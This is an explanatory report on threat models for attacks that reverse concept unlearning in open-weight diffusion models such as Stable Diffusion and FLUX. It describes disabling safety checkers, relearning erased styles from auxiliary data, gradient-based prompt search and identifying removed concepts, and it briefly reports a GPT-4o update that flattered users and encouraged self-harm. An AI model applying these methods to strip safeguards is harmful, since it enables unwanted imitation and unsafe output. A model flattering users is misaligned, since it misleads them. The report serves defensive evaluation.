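# Threat models for attacks on unlearned diffusion models: released weights and documented prompts

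## Diffusion models, unlearning and the attacker to be described

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps, until the result is a picture that fits a class label such as "automobile" or a written prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures, often gathered from the web, and the models can produce images that an artist, a regulator or the developer doesn't want, such as close imitations of a painter's style. Unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen class, style or other concept. Much of the literature calls this concept erasure.

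Whether unlearning holds depends on who tries to undo it. Someone with a copy of the model on their own computer can try more than someone who can only type prompts into a website. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, holds and can do. A common one for unlearned diffusion models gives the attacker the released weights (the numbers that the network learned in training) and the documented format of its prompts. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe this attacker in a few lines and then use that access to reverse several unlearning methods. Without some idea of how diffusion models work, it is hard to judge how much this access allows.

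### Training a network to predict noise

Training begins with a real picture $x_0$ and its label or caption $c$. The training program picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes picture and noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The developer chooses the numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance so that they fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At a low step the picture is almost clean, and at step $T$ almost nothing of it remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives the noisy picture, the step number and the condition, and returns a guess at the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error of that guess small on average over the dataset $D$:

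$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c)\in D,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the noise-prediction loss from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The derivation from probability theory puts a weight in front of each term, which the paper drops to simplify the loss. This reduces the emphasis on steps with very little noise, so training focuses on the harder ones. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) gives 1,000 as an example of the number of steps, though faster samplers skip some of them.

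Many unlearning methods later minimise the same loss on pictures of what the model should retain, and the attack of Yuan and colleagues minimises it on pictures the attacker has gathered.

Some newer models predict a different quantity. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that FLUX mixes picture and noise along a straight line and predicts a velocity, which is the noise minus the clean picture. An attack written for one kind of model may need adapting for the other, but the description of the attacker can stay the same.

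### How a label or prompt steers the picture

In the small models that Yuan and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the condition $c$ is just the class label. Text-to-image models need something richer. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, pass the prompt through a text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors, and feed these to the denoising network by cross-attention:

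$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each location in the half-finished image has a query (a row of $Q$), and each piece of the prompt has a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The queries and keys have dimension $d$. The output at each location is a weighted average of the values, with most weight on the pieces whose keys match the location's query. This lets the word "automobile" affect the part of the image where a car is forming.

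Most systems then strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). A single network learns to predict noise both with the condition and without it, the latter by receiving an empty "null" token $\varnothing$ in its place. At generation time the program combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \beta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

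The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and $\beta$ sets its weight. At $\beta = 0$ the prompt has no effect. According to the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026), when $\beta$ is above 1 the model also moves away from its unguided prediction, so pictures fit the prompt better and vary less.

Unlearning might work by shrinking the bracketed term. One well-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion, trains the network until its prediction for the unwanted concept matches its prediction for no concept. The term then shrinks towards zero, so the prompt has little influence on the image.

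### What a released checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a file of trained weights that others can load. For text-to-image models, it is usually a folder of several such files. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of this research, denoises a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, because working on full-size pixels takes far more computation. An encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per location, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the first versions. A 512-by-512 colour picture of 786,432 numbers thus becomes a latent of 16,384, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

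The file list of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* follows this division of labour:

- The denoising network (the folder "unet") holds the weights that predict noise.
- The text encoder, with a tokenizer that cuts the prompt into pieces, holds the weights that turn words into vectors.
- The image encoder and decoder (the folder "vae") translate between pixels and latents.
- The scheduler holds the settings for the noise steps.
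- The safety checker is a further network, which does no drawing.

Unlearning usually changes only the denoising network. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is CLIP, a ready-made model that the developers left fixed, and Yuan and colleagues keep it frozen during both the unlearning and the attack in their art-style experiments. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) also leave it unchanged in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, and say that all earlier work in the area does the same. That claim seems too broad, but when the encoder is frozen, the words "Van Gogh" produce the same vectors after unlearning as before, and only the network that takes those vectors as input has changed.

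### Removing one concept and keeping the rest

The definition that Yuan and colleagues give uses two sets of pictures. The unlearning set $D_u$ holds pictures with the concept to remove, and the retain set $D_r$ holds pictures without it. An unlearning method $\mathcal{M}$ takes the original model $\theta_p$ and both sets, and returns the unlearned model:

$$\theta_u = \mathcal{M}(\theta_p, D_r, D_u)$$

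The method aims to stop the model from generating pictures that contain the concept, while keeping its other pictures distributed like the original model's pictures without the concept. In practice, researchers use the retain set as a stand-in for that distribution.

When "automobile" is unlearned from a CIFAR-10 model, the unlearning set is the 5,000 training pictures of automobiles and the retain set is the other 45,000. Yuan and colleagues check the removal by generating 1,000 pictures with the label "automobile" and counting how many a separate classifier recognises as automobiles. They measure preservation with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far two collections of pictures differ statistically. A lower FID is better.

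Removing a concept and preserving a model's other outputs are each easy alone. A model that outputs only static produces no automobiles, and leaving the original model unchanged preserves everything. All three methods in the CIFAR-10 test reduced the automobile count to zero, so that figure alone would make them look equal. Their FID scores (lower is better) were 16.7 for DiMUM, the paper's own method, 17.9 for SalUn, an existing method, and 39.1 for Sfront, another existing method, whose images were deteriorating after about 2,000 steps of unlearning.

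Other researchers add to these two aims. Mansi and colleagues add efficiency, meaning that unlearning should need little computation and little unsafe data. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) keeps the same two aims and adds persistence, meaning that the concept should stay away after later users train the model further on unrelated material. The original two aims apply only to $\theta_u$ as the developer releases it. A relearning attack, which trains the unlearned model further until the concept returns, produces a different set of weights that those aims don't cover. A developer who wants to make a promise about those weights has to specify which attackers it covers.

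### Filters around a model and changes inside it

Unlearning is one of several ways to stop a model from producing something, and the differences between them matter once an attacker has the model's files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish external safeguards, which detect or correct a bad prompt before it reaches the model, from internal ones, which change the model's parameters and features. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, group prompt filters and safety checkers as methods that leave the parameters unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has such a safety checker, which CompVis stores in a separate 1.22-gigabyte file alongside the image model, and someone who runs the model locally can leave it out.

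A change to the weights leaves no separate part to remove. If the concept is gone, its removal is encoded in the same weights that generate everything else. Steering methods fall between filters and weight changes. Mansi and colleagues describe them as pushing the generation away from a concept while it runs, without altering any weights. For someone with the files, these methods behave much like filters, because the steering is extra code around an unchanged network.

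Labels in the literature do not always match this distinction. Yuan and colleagues divide unlearning into "filter-based" and "finetuning-based" methods and attack only the second kind, partly because users can remove filters from the code. Yet their filter-based group includes Unified Concept Editing, which they themselves describe as modifying the weights of the cross-attention layers, so deleting code would not undo it. Mansi and colleagues also list it as a method that changes weights. The location of the change is therefore a better guide than the method's label to whether a defence survives release.

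### The five fields of a threat model

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, knowledge, and capabilities and access. Mansi and colleagues organise their threat model in nearly the same way, under goal, knowledge and capabilities. Splitting off two more fields, data and budget, helps when describing attacks on unlearned models, because an attacker who retrains a model needs images to train on and computation to train with. Tae and colleagues list "computational access sufficient to update the victim parameters" among the things their attacker has.

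Access is the field with the most settled vocabulary. Truong and colleagues define three levels, and Wei and colleagues repeat them almost unchanged:

- With query-only or black-box access, the attacker sends prompts and sees the finished pictures, and learns nothing about the weights or architecture.
- With grey-box access, the attacker can also extract what the denoising network puts out at each intermediate step, but still cannot see the weights.
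- With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, the architecture and the source code.

Both surveys call the black-box setting the most realistic, but they also call white-box conditions common in the open-source community. These claims are compatible because an attacker's access depends on how the model is distributed. Query-only access is the natural assumption for a model behind a company's website, while anyone who downloads a checkpoint has white-box access.

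The term "white-box" does not specify what an attacker may do with the weights. Someone who has them can read them, change them, or differentiate through them, which means computing how a small change in the prompt would change the output. Differentiation makes the search for a working prompt far more efficient. Mansi and colleagues test changes to the released model separately from their main evaluation, where the strongest attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the unlearning procedure but works only through prompts. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) reserves "white-box" for attacks that exploit gradients or internal signals and puts "weight-space" attacks in a separate category. A threat model should therefore state whether the attacker may change the weights.

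### The attacker of Yuan and colleagues

The attacker model in Yuan and colleagues fills four of the five fields.

| Field | What it settles | The attacker of Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success | Reverse the unlearning, so that the model generates the removed concept again |
| Access | What the attacker can see and change | The parameters of the unlearned model, which the attacker trains further |
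| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model and its unlearning | The prompt format; no prior knowledge of which concept is missing |
| Data | What the attacker can train on | The leaked retain set, or an auxiliary set that resembles it |
| Budget | How much computation, time or querying the attacker can afford | Not stated |

The paper assumes that the attacker "has access to the parameters of the targeted CDM" (conditional diffusion model), on the grounds that providers often publish pretrained models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. It counts the noise schedule among the parameters, so the attacker has everything needed to compute the loss.

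The paper assumes that the attacker knows which class labels exist and how users are meant to word text prompts. Model documentation commonly supplies both. The paper lists this knowledge under capabilities and the attacker's datasets under background knowledge. The table swaps the two categories, because datasets are something the attacker has rather than knows.

The data assumption has two versions. In the version more favourable to the attacker, the retain set itself has leaked. In the other, which the paper describes as realistic and easy to achieve, the attacker has only an auxiliary set with a similar distribution, such as a collection of generated pictures. Neither set contains the removed concept.

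The assumptions don't include a budget for the attacker. Step counts appear only in the experiments, where the attack ran for 60,000 steps on the small CIFAR-10 models and 10,000 on the large art-style model. Unlearning had taken 1,000 to 20,000 steps on the small models and 1,000 to 5,000 on the large one, so the attacker in the main comparisons trained for more steps than the defender. Training the original CIFAR-10 model had taken a million steps. A reader cannot tell from these experimental settings how much effort the authors would consider too much for a real attacker.

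### Why an open field empties the claim

The claim "this model is robust" has no definite meaning until every field of the threat model is filled in, because changing one entry can change whether the same weights count as robust.

Whether an attack has succeeded depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose that after an attack a model draws the removed class in 2 of every 100 pictures. If the goal is a stream of imitations on demand, the defence has largely worked. But an attacker who needs only one picture of the class and can generate 100 pictures will get at least one with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, if the draws are independent. Mansi and colleagues define their attacker's goal in this weaker sense, as finding that at least one prompt exists whose picture contains the concept, but they measure the share of prompts that succeed. Both are reasonable to report, but a low share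 does not show that the attacker has failed by the stated goal.

The attacker's access can just as easily change whether a defence counts as robust. A defence may withstand every prompt that an attacker can find with full access to the gradients and still fail after a few hundred steps of training. Its developer could truthfully call it robust to white-box attack, but a reader who is thinking of Yuan and colleagues' attacker would draw the wrong conclusion.

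The precautions worth taking depend on what the attacker needs to know. The attacker described by Tae and colleagues needs the prompt for the target concept from the start. The attacker described by Yuan and colleagues can train without knowing which concept was removed, and needs its name only when prompting for an image. Keeping the removed concept secret might hinder the first attacker but would do little to slow the second attacker's training.

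The data field determines what we can conclude from a successful attack. If the auxiliary set contained Van Gogh paintings, recovering the Van Gogh style would show only that a diffusion model can learn a style from examples. Because the set contains none, the style must have come from something the unlearning left in the weights. Two experiments with the same recovery rate can therefore support different conclusions about the unlearning method.

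The attacker's budget is the easiest part of a threat model to leave out, but no defence could pass without a limit on it. CompVis put the training of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and someone with that much computation and a suitable dataset could train a new model that includes the concept. Robustness can therefore only mean that recovering the concept requires some stated amount of resources, and that amount is interesting only while it is well below what training a new model would require. If a defence holds for 60,000 steps of the attack by Yuan and colleagues, the result covers only those 60,000 steps. Whether that is a lot depends on the attacker's resources, which Yuan and colleagues do not specify.

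## Establishing what access the released weights give

Yuan and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion 1.4 to justify their assumption about access. Researchers still test unlearning methods on this model. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a new method on it and on a newer open model, Z-Image. The terms of Stable Diffusion 1.4's release are public, so readers can see what users gained by downloading it and what its developers could no longer control.

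### The release of Stable Diffusion 1.4

The developers first shared Stable Diffusion with researchers under terms that barred them from redistributing the weights without consent. Rombach and Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced those terms with a licence dated 22 August 2022 that allows redistribution. Stability AI, which led the public launch, explained in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that anyone may use the model, commercially or not, as long as they include the licence with every copy and give it to the users of any service built on the model. The announcement linked to the weights, the code and the model card.

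From there a user gets to white-box access in a few steps:

1. The user downloads the files from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The whole folder that CompVis put there takes up 11 GB.
2. The user loads them with Diffusers, a free software library. Its code defines the architecture, so the user has no need to reconstruct it.
3. The user generates pictures at home. Stability AI put the memory needed at 6.9 GB on a graphics card. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* has instructions for cards with less than 4 GB, which store each number in 16 bits instead of 32.
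4. The user keeps the files, and can copy them to another disk or upload them somewhere else.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that developers generally lack this central control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer also can't limit the number of requests, so an attacker can try 100,000 prompts with only time and electricity.

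A threat model cannot treat the licence as a limit on access, because the files work equally well for a user who breaks it. The licence still applies. The model card lists sharing copyrighted material in violation of that material's terms of use as misuse, and someone who ignores such conditions may face a legal claim.

### The safety filter

According to its Hugging Face model card, Stable Diffusion is intended to be run with its safety checker. The checker measures how close each finished picture is to a fixed list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts, and compares each result with a threshold that the developers set by hand. The developers kept the list hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

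Keeping the list secret could slow down someone who sees only a website's output, but it does little against someone who runs the model locally, because they can run it without the checker and don't need to know what is on the list. Stability AI told users that the filter's settings "can be readily adjusted". Casper and colleagues say that such external tools are valuable to release with a model, but "trivial" for its users to disable.

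Zheng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to steering methods, so their threat model includes only defenses that change the parameters before release.

The checker wouldn't block the concepts in most unlearning experiments anyway, because it looks for unsafe content. A picture of an automobile or a landscape in the style of Van Gogh would pass. A developer who wants to stop a released model from imitating Van Gogh can only build that restriction into the weights.

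### Reading, differentiating and changing the weights

"White-box access" covers three abilities that allow different attacks and need different amounts of hardware. The memory figures below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training figure is an estimate based on the size of the model's denoising network, which has 860 million weights according to a copy of the project's description on GitLink.

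| Power | What the attacker does | Attack it allows | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Runs the model, records its intermediate results, compares its weights with another checkpoint's | Trying prompts without limit; finding which layers unlearning changed | None to compare files; roughly 4 to 7 GB to generate |
| Differentiating | Computes how a small change in the prompt would change the output | Searching for a working prompt step by step | As for generating, plus room for intermediate results |
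| Changing | Trains the weights further, edits them or replaces them | Relearning the concept; swapping a component | About 14 GB plus intermediate results for full training; much less with an adapter |

An attacker who reads the released weights cannot interpret a single weight on its own, and the file does not list the removed concepts. An attacker who also has the original model can subtract one set of weights from the other to find where the unlearning took place, for instance only in the cross-attention layers. This comparison does not by itself produce an image of the removed concept.

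Differentiating turns the search for a prompt from guesswork into an optimisation. Suppose the attacker has a painting in the removed style and adds noise to it to get $x_t$. Let $e$ be the vectors that represent the prompt. The attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and repeatedly adjusts $e$ to reduce the model's error on that painting, with $\eta$ as the size of each adjustment:

$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\nabla_e\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e)\rVert^2$$

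If the error becomes small, the attacker has found input vectors that still lead the unlearned model towards the style. Someone running the model locally can feed these vectors straight into the denoising network, without finding words that produce them. Finding such words is harder, but the resulting prompt could also work on a website that runs the same model, where the attacker has no access to the weights.

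Yuan and colleagues object that the prompt-optimising attacks they review need pictures of the removed concept and prior knowledge of it. One of those attacks also needs a second diffusion model, and another needs a trained classifier. These requirements belong in the knowledge and data fields of a threat model, because an attacker with complete access to the weights can still be unable to run such an attack without a suitable picture.

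Changing the weights by training uses the same kind of calculation, but the weights move and the prompts stay fixed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the noise-prediction loss on whatever pictures the attacker has. Training on them takes more memory because the computer has to store four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient, and two running averages kept by AdamW, the optimiser used to train Stable Diffusion. At four bytes each, that makes 16 bytes per weight, or 13.8 GB for 860 million weights. The intermediate results take additional memory, which depends on the resolution and on how many pictures the attacker processes at once. A gaming card with 24 GB should be enough for small batches.

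Training an adapter takes much less memory than fine-tuning all the weights. The attacker freezes the released weights and, for each layer, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the layer's weights. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 contain 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Experiments would have to show whether such a small change can reverse a given unlearning method, but an attacker short of memory would probably try it early.

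An attacker can make some changes to a released model without any training. Zheng and colleagues mention AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder and not the denoising network. Stable Diffusion's standard CLIP encoder can be downloaded separately, so if a developer unlearned a concept only in the encoder, an attacker could swap the standard one back in and restore the original system. Such a defence could work well against prompt attacks on a hosted service but offer almost no protection once the weights are public.

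Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who does much less than released weights allow. They study what they call the open-weight deployment setting, where the attacker runs the model privately, but their attacker only varies the wording of prompts. They exclude further training because it can in principle reintroduce any erased concept. This is a fair reason to exclude an attacker who trains on pictures of the concept, but a weaker reason to exclude the attacker that Yuan and colleagues describe, who has no such pictures and whose success would show that the unlearning itself had failed.

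### How far safeguards inside the weights can hold

Casper and colleagues, writing in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, set out open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They write that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous". They cite studies in which even benign further training brought out harmful behaviour, and they note that users have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained away.

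Much of this evidence concerns language models, where the safeguard is often a trained tendency to refuse requests. Unlearning in an image model is meant to remove the ability to produce something, so how fast refusals disappear is a poor guide to how fast a painting style would return. The general point applies more easily to image models, since it assumes only that a user who can train a model can teach it things.

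Casper and colleagues see more promise in keeping unwanted material out of the training data. In the language-model studies they review, filtering out a whole scientific field made models more resistant to later retraining, but filtering aimed at simple tendencies such as toxicity, or at narrow scientific topics, did not. It is hard to say which of these a painter's style resembles. Filtering also can't help a developer who has already trained the model, which is the situation unlearning is for.

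They also recommend releasing models in stages, starting with partial access, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and adjust the safeguards. For unlearning, this would mean that before releasing the weights, the developer tests against attackers who can change them. If the model is tested only after release and fails, the developer can publish a better version but cannot withdraw the first.

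### The removal of version 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 offers a test of what withdrawing released weights achieves. Runway, an AI company, created the model and published it on Hugging Face in 2022. Stanford researchers later found images of child abuse in its training data, and critics asked platforms why they still hosted it. Runway deleted it in August 2024. ABC News, in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, quoted Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), safety experts wrote that they thought their own questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down.

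By then the files had spread widely. According to the article in IEEE Spectrum, the data scientist Jeff Allen counted more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in one month. The model also remained on Civitai, another site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

Copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face as well. A group interested in "legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models" maintains one, last updated on 7 September 2024. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* page shows 2.36 million downloads. Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the past month, so people were still downloading this copy in large numbers. Other users uploaded a mirror of the Runway repository and an archival copy, the second expressly because Runway had taken down its page.

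Finding a replacement for a deleted model repository takes very little skill. In a forum thread titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user called aki0327 wanted to train the model further but could no longer open the page with its licence agreement. Another user replied that the repository was gone and named one with the same content.

Runway's removal probably stopped some people, such as those whose software looked for the files at the old address. But someone who wanted the weights could still get them within minutes, and nobody could delete the copies already on private disks. Casper and colleagues make the same point by comparing two OpenAI language models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded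 over 3 million times a month.

A threat model for a released checkpoint should assume that access is permanent. It should also account for attacks that don't exist yet, because an attacker can keep the file until someone publishes a better method.

### Open-weight image models in late 2026

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is more than four years old, but developers still publish image models in much the same way. On its *Stable Safety* page, Stability AI commits to releasing its models as open code, along with their parameters. Black Forest Labs, which Rombach, Esser and Andreas Blattmann founded in 2024 after leaving Stability AI, publishes some of its FLUX models and keeps others on its servers.

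In August 2024 the company released FLUX.1 in three versions. Schnell and Dev had downloadable weights, Schnell under the permissive Apache licence and Dev under a non-commercial one, while Pro was available only as a hosted service. The second generation followed the same pattern, with FLUX.2 Dev released in November 2025 and smaller models called Klein in January 2026. The main FLUX.3 model, released in July 2026, is proprietary. A smaller model, FLUX.3 Klein, followed in October under its own licence.

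A non-commercial licence doesn't change the access field, because someone who downloads FLUX.1 Dev can read its weights, compute gradients through them and modify them, just as they could with the Apache-licensed Schnell.

Size matters more. The table gives estimates of the memory needed to hold each denoising network at 16 bits per weight, and to train all of it at 16 bytes per weight, as above. Neither estimate includes memory for intermediate results.

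| Model | Weights in the denoising network | To hold it | To train all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.86 billion | 1.7 GB | 14 GB |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 64 GB |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 144 GB |
| FLUX.1 Schnell and Dev | 12 billion | 24 GB | 192 GB |

An attacker cannot fully train FLUX.1 on a single gaming card, and would have to rent several data-centre cards or train only an adapter. An experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore understate the resources that the same attack would need on a current model, even though the attacker has the same access to both.

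The text encoders have grown too. FLUX.2 Dev processes prompts with a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The encoder adds less to the compute and memory an attack needs than its size suggests, because an attacker who leaves it frozen can convert all the training prompts into vectors once and then unload the encoder.

Some newer models are also distilled, meaning the developer trained them to produce a picture in a few steps instead of many. Further training with the ordinary loss might damage that ability, so an attack could fail for reasons unrelated to the unlearning. Black Forest Labs has published undistilled "Base" versions of both FLUX.2 Klein models, and these versions avoid the problem.

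### Hosted models and leaks

Many of the best-known image generators have no public weights. OpenAI offers its GPT Image models through ChatGPT and an API, and the Pro versions of FLUX are also available only as a service. An attacker would have white-box access to such a model only if someone stole the weights or an insider leaked them.

The best-documented leak of an image model involved NovelAI, a subscription service from the American company Anlatan. NovelAI introduced an image generator based on Stable Diffusion on 3 October 2022, and a breach exposed its source code three days later. The weights seem to have leaked too. A takedown notice that a user copied into a Hugging Face post about the model anything-v3.0 refers to "leaked checkpoint" files for NovelAI. In a notice to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) wrote that it had caught the same user distributing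 "our model and development code" for the second time. The notice listed one repository with links to the leaked software and 23 copies of it by other users. Eight weeks after the breach, Anlatan was in much the same position as a developer who had published the model on purpose.

Stable Diffusion may have leaked before its public release, while the terms for researchers still prohibited sharing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* entry dates a reported leak on the anonymous forum 4chan to 17 August 2022, five days before the date on the public licence. The entry is based on a single report. If it is accurate, limiting the weights to people who had agreed not to share them did not keep them private until the launch.

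Both cases date from 2022 and involve small organisations, one of which was about to publish its model anyway. They show that theft is a realistic way to obtain white-box access, but we can't estimate from them how likely theft is at a large company with better security. Someone who tests a hosted model against a white-box attacker should say that the test assumes the weights have already been stolen. It is better to assume that an ordinary customer can only query the model.

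One exception is that some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own pictures, as Black Forest Labs has done for FLUX Pro since January 2025. The customer can then change the model without being able to read its weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how training removes safeguards used such services. The provider keeps its filters and can inspect uploaded pictures. That inspection would catch someone who tried to teach the model Van Gogh's style from his paintings, but it would probably miss the attack of Yuan and colleagues, because none of the pictures in their auxiliary set show the removed concept.

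## Working out what the documented prompts tell an attacker

An attacker who knows how to prompt a model can generate the auxiliary set required for the attack of Yuan and colleagues. How much more the attacker learns depends on the prompt format. A list of ten labels includes the name of the removed concept, while an instruction to type a description in English reveals almost nothing.

### What an attacker does with the format

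A known format has three uses:

- The attacker can generate an auxiliary set. In the art-style experiment, Yuan and colleagues used the prompts for 49 retained styles and 20 objects, and made as many pictures as the retain set holds, which comes to 19,600 at 20 per prompt. Every picture came with its prompt, and the training loss needs both.
- The attacker can check whether a concept has returned. Yuan and colleagues prompted the attacked models for pictures in the Van Gogh style and passed the results to a style classifier. They counted a picture if Van Gogh was among the classifier's three likeliest answers, which is a lenient rule. A real attacker could simply look at the pictures.
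- The attacker can narrow the search for what is missing by trying the available prompts and looking for wrong results. After two of the unlearning methods in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the label "automobile" produced birds.

### A label list, a template and free text

The CIFAR-10 models accept only ten labels. An attacker who has the list knows every class a model could draw on request, including the removed one, and can try all ten in a few minutes.

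The art-style experiment used a template. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for testing unlearning. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used an online service to restyle them in 60 artistic styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results, with captions of the form "An image of {CLASS} in {ART STYLE} style." Their tests cover 50 of the styles and reserve the other ten for later work. Yuan and colleagues attacked unlearned versions of this model.

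With 20 object classes and 50 styles, the template gives 1,000 prompts. An attacker can name every style once with 50 of them and, by cycling through the objects, also name every object at least twice. Picking prompts at random would rarely hit the removed style, since each style appears in only 20 prompts (2%) and each object in 50 (5%). Only a removed combination, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style, could require all 1,000, because a single prompt names it.

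The attacker also learns from the template how to word a request for a style. Some style names are ordinary words, such as "Winter", "Bricks", "Joy" and "French". A request for "horses in winter" would probably produce horses in snow, and an attacker who didn't know the template might conclude that the Winter style was gone when the prompt had only described the season. Small changes to the template's wording may matter less. Zhang and colleagues give it both with and without the final word "style".

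Stable Diffusion normally takes free text, so no list of valid prompts exists. An attacker could roughly estimate the number of candidates from the vocabulary in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, which Kaiyuan Deng and colleagues released in October 2026. The vocabulary combines an English word list with 1,000 object names and has 73,406 entries. The table assumes five pictures per prompt, the number Zhang and colleagues used to check their own model, and a graphics card that makes one picture a second.

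| Format | What the attacker tries | Pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label list (CIFAR-10) | 10 labels | 50 | Under a minute |
| Template (UnlearnCanvas) | 50 prompts that cover every style and object | 250 | 4 minutes |
| Template (UnlearnCanvas) | All 1,000 prompts | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| Free text | 73,406 single entries | 367,030 | 4 days |
| Free text | 5.4 billion pairs of entries | 27 billion | Over 850 years |

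Four days is a long wait, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. However, many concepts, such as "Van Gogh", need more than one word, and nobody can try every pair. Most pairs are nonsense, so a sensible attacker would begin with the things people ask developers to remove, such as the names of living artists, and might succeed quickly. But the attacker could never be sure that the list was complete, as they could with ten labels.

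### Damage around the removed concept

Trying every label reveals the removed concept only if the model fails more clearly on that concept than on its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of failure for nine unlearning methods by generating pictures and checking whether a classifier found the style or object named in the prompt. The table shows the share of pictures in which the classifier did not find it, for four of the methods. CA (Concept Ablation) retrains the model to draw something more general in place of the removed concept.

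| Method | Removed style | Other styles | Removed object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 99% | 19% | 92% | 44% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 98% | 40% | 94% | 61% |
| SalUn | 86% | 10% | 87% | 4% |
| CA | 61% | 4% | 47% | 10% |

After SalUn, an attacker who tried all 20 objects would probably identify the removed one immediately. After Unified Concept Editing, the model fails to generate the other objects 61% of the time on average, so some of them could easily look as thoroughly removed as the real target. Poor preservation of other concepts is otherwise a defect, but here it makes the removed object harder to identify.

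The wrong pictures also differ by method. Zhang and colleagues found that Erased Stable Diffusion turned most removed objects into something like waves or trees, while SalUn replaced them with a range of other recognisable objects. When Erased Stable Diffusion removed the sea, the waves it produced instead still looked like the sea, so an attacker looking for labels that produce the wrong picture could miss that one.

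When prompts are free text, unlearning can also damage concepts that no list would connect with the target. Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) that removing the Van Gogh style often suppressed stars, and that removing the tench, a fish, suppressed fresh water. They prompted each model for stars and checked whether an image-recognition model ranked "stars" above 80 unrelated object names as a description of the picture. It did so for 89% of the original model's pictures, but only 31% after the STEREO method had removed Van Gogh and 5% after MACE had. An attacker who noticed the missing stars might think of *The Starry Night* and guess the painter, or might spend a long time trying to recover stars.

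Deng and colleagues measured how well this kind of search works when the attacker also has the original model. They generated pictures of 1,000 named objects with both models and ranked the names by how much the evidence for each object dropped from the original model to the unlearned one. They also supplied the number of removed objects, which a real attacker would have to guess. With one object removed, the top-ranked name was correct for 76% to 92% of the models, depending on the unlearning method. With five removed, the top five names included only 16% to 52% of the removed objects.

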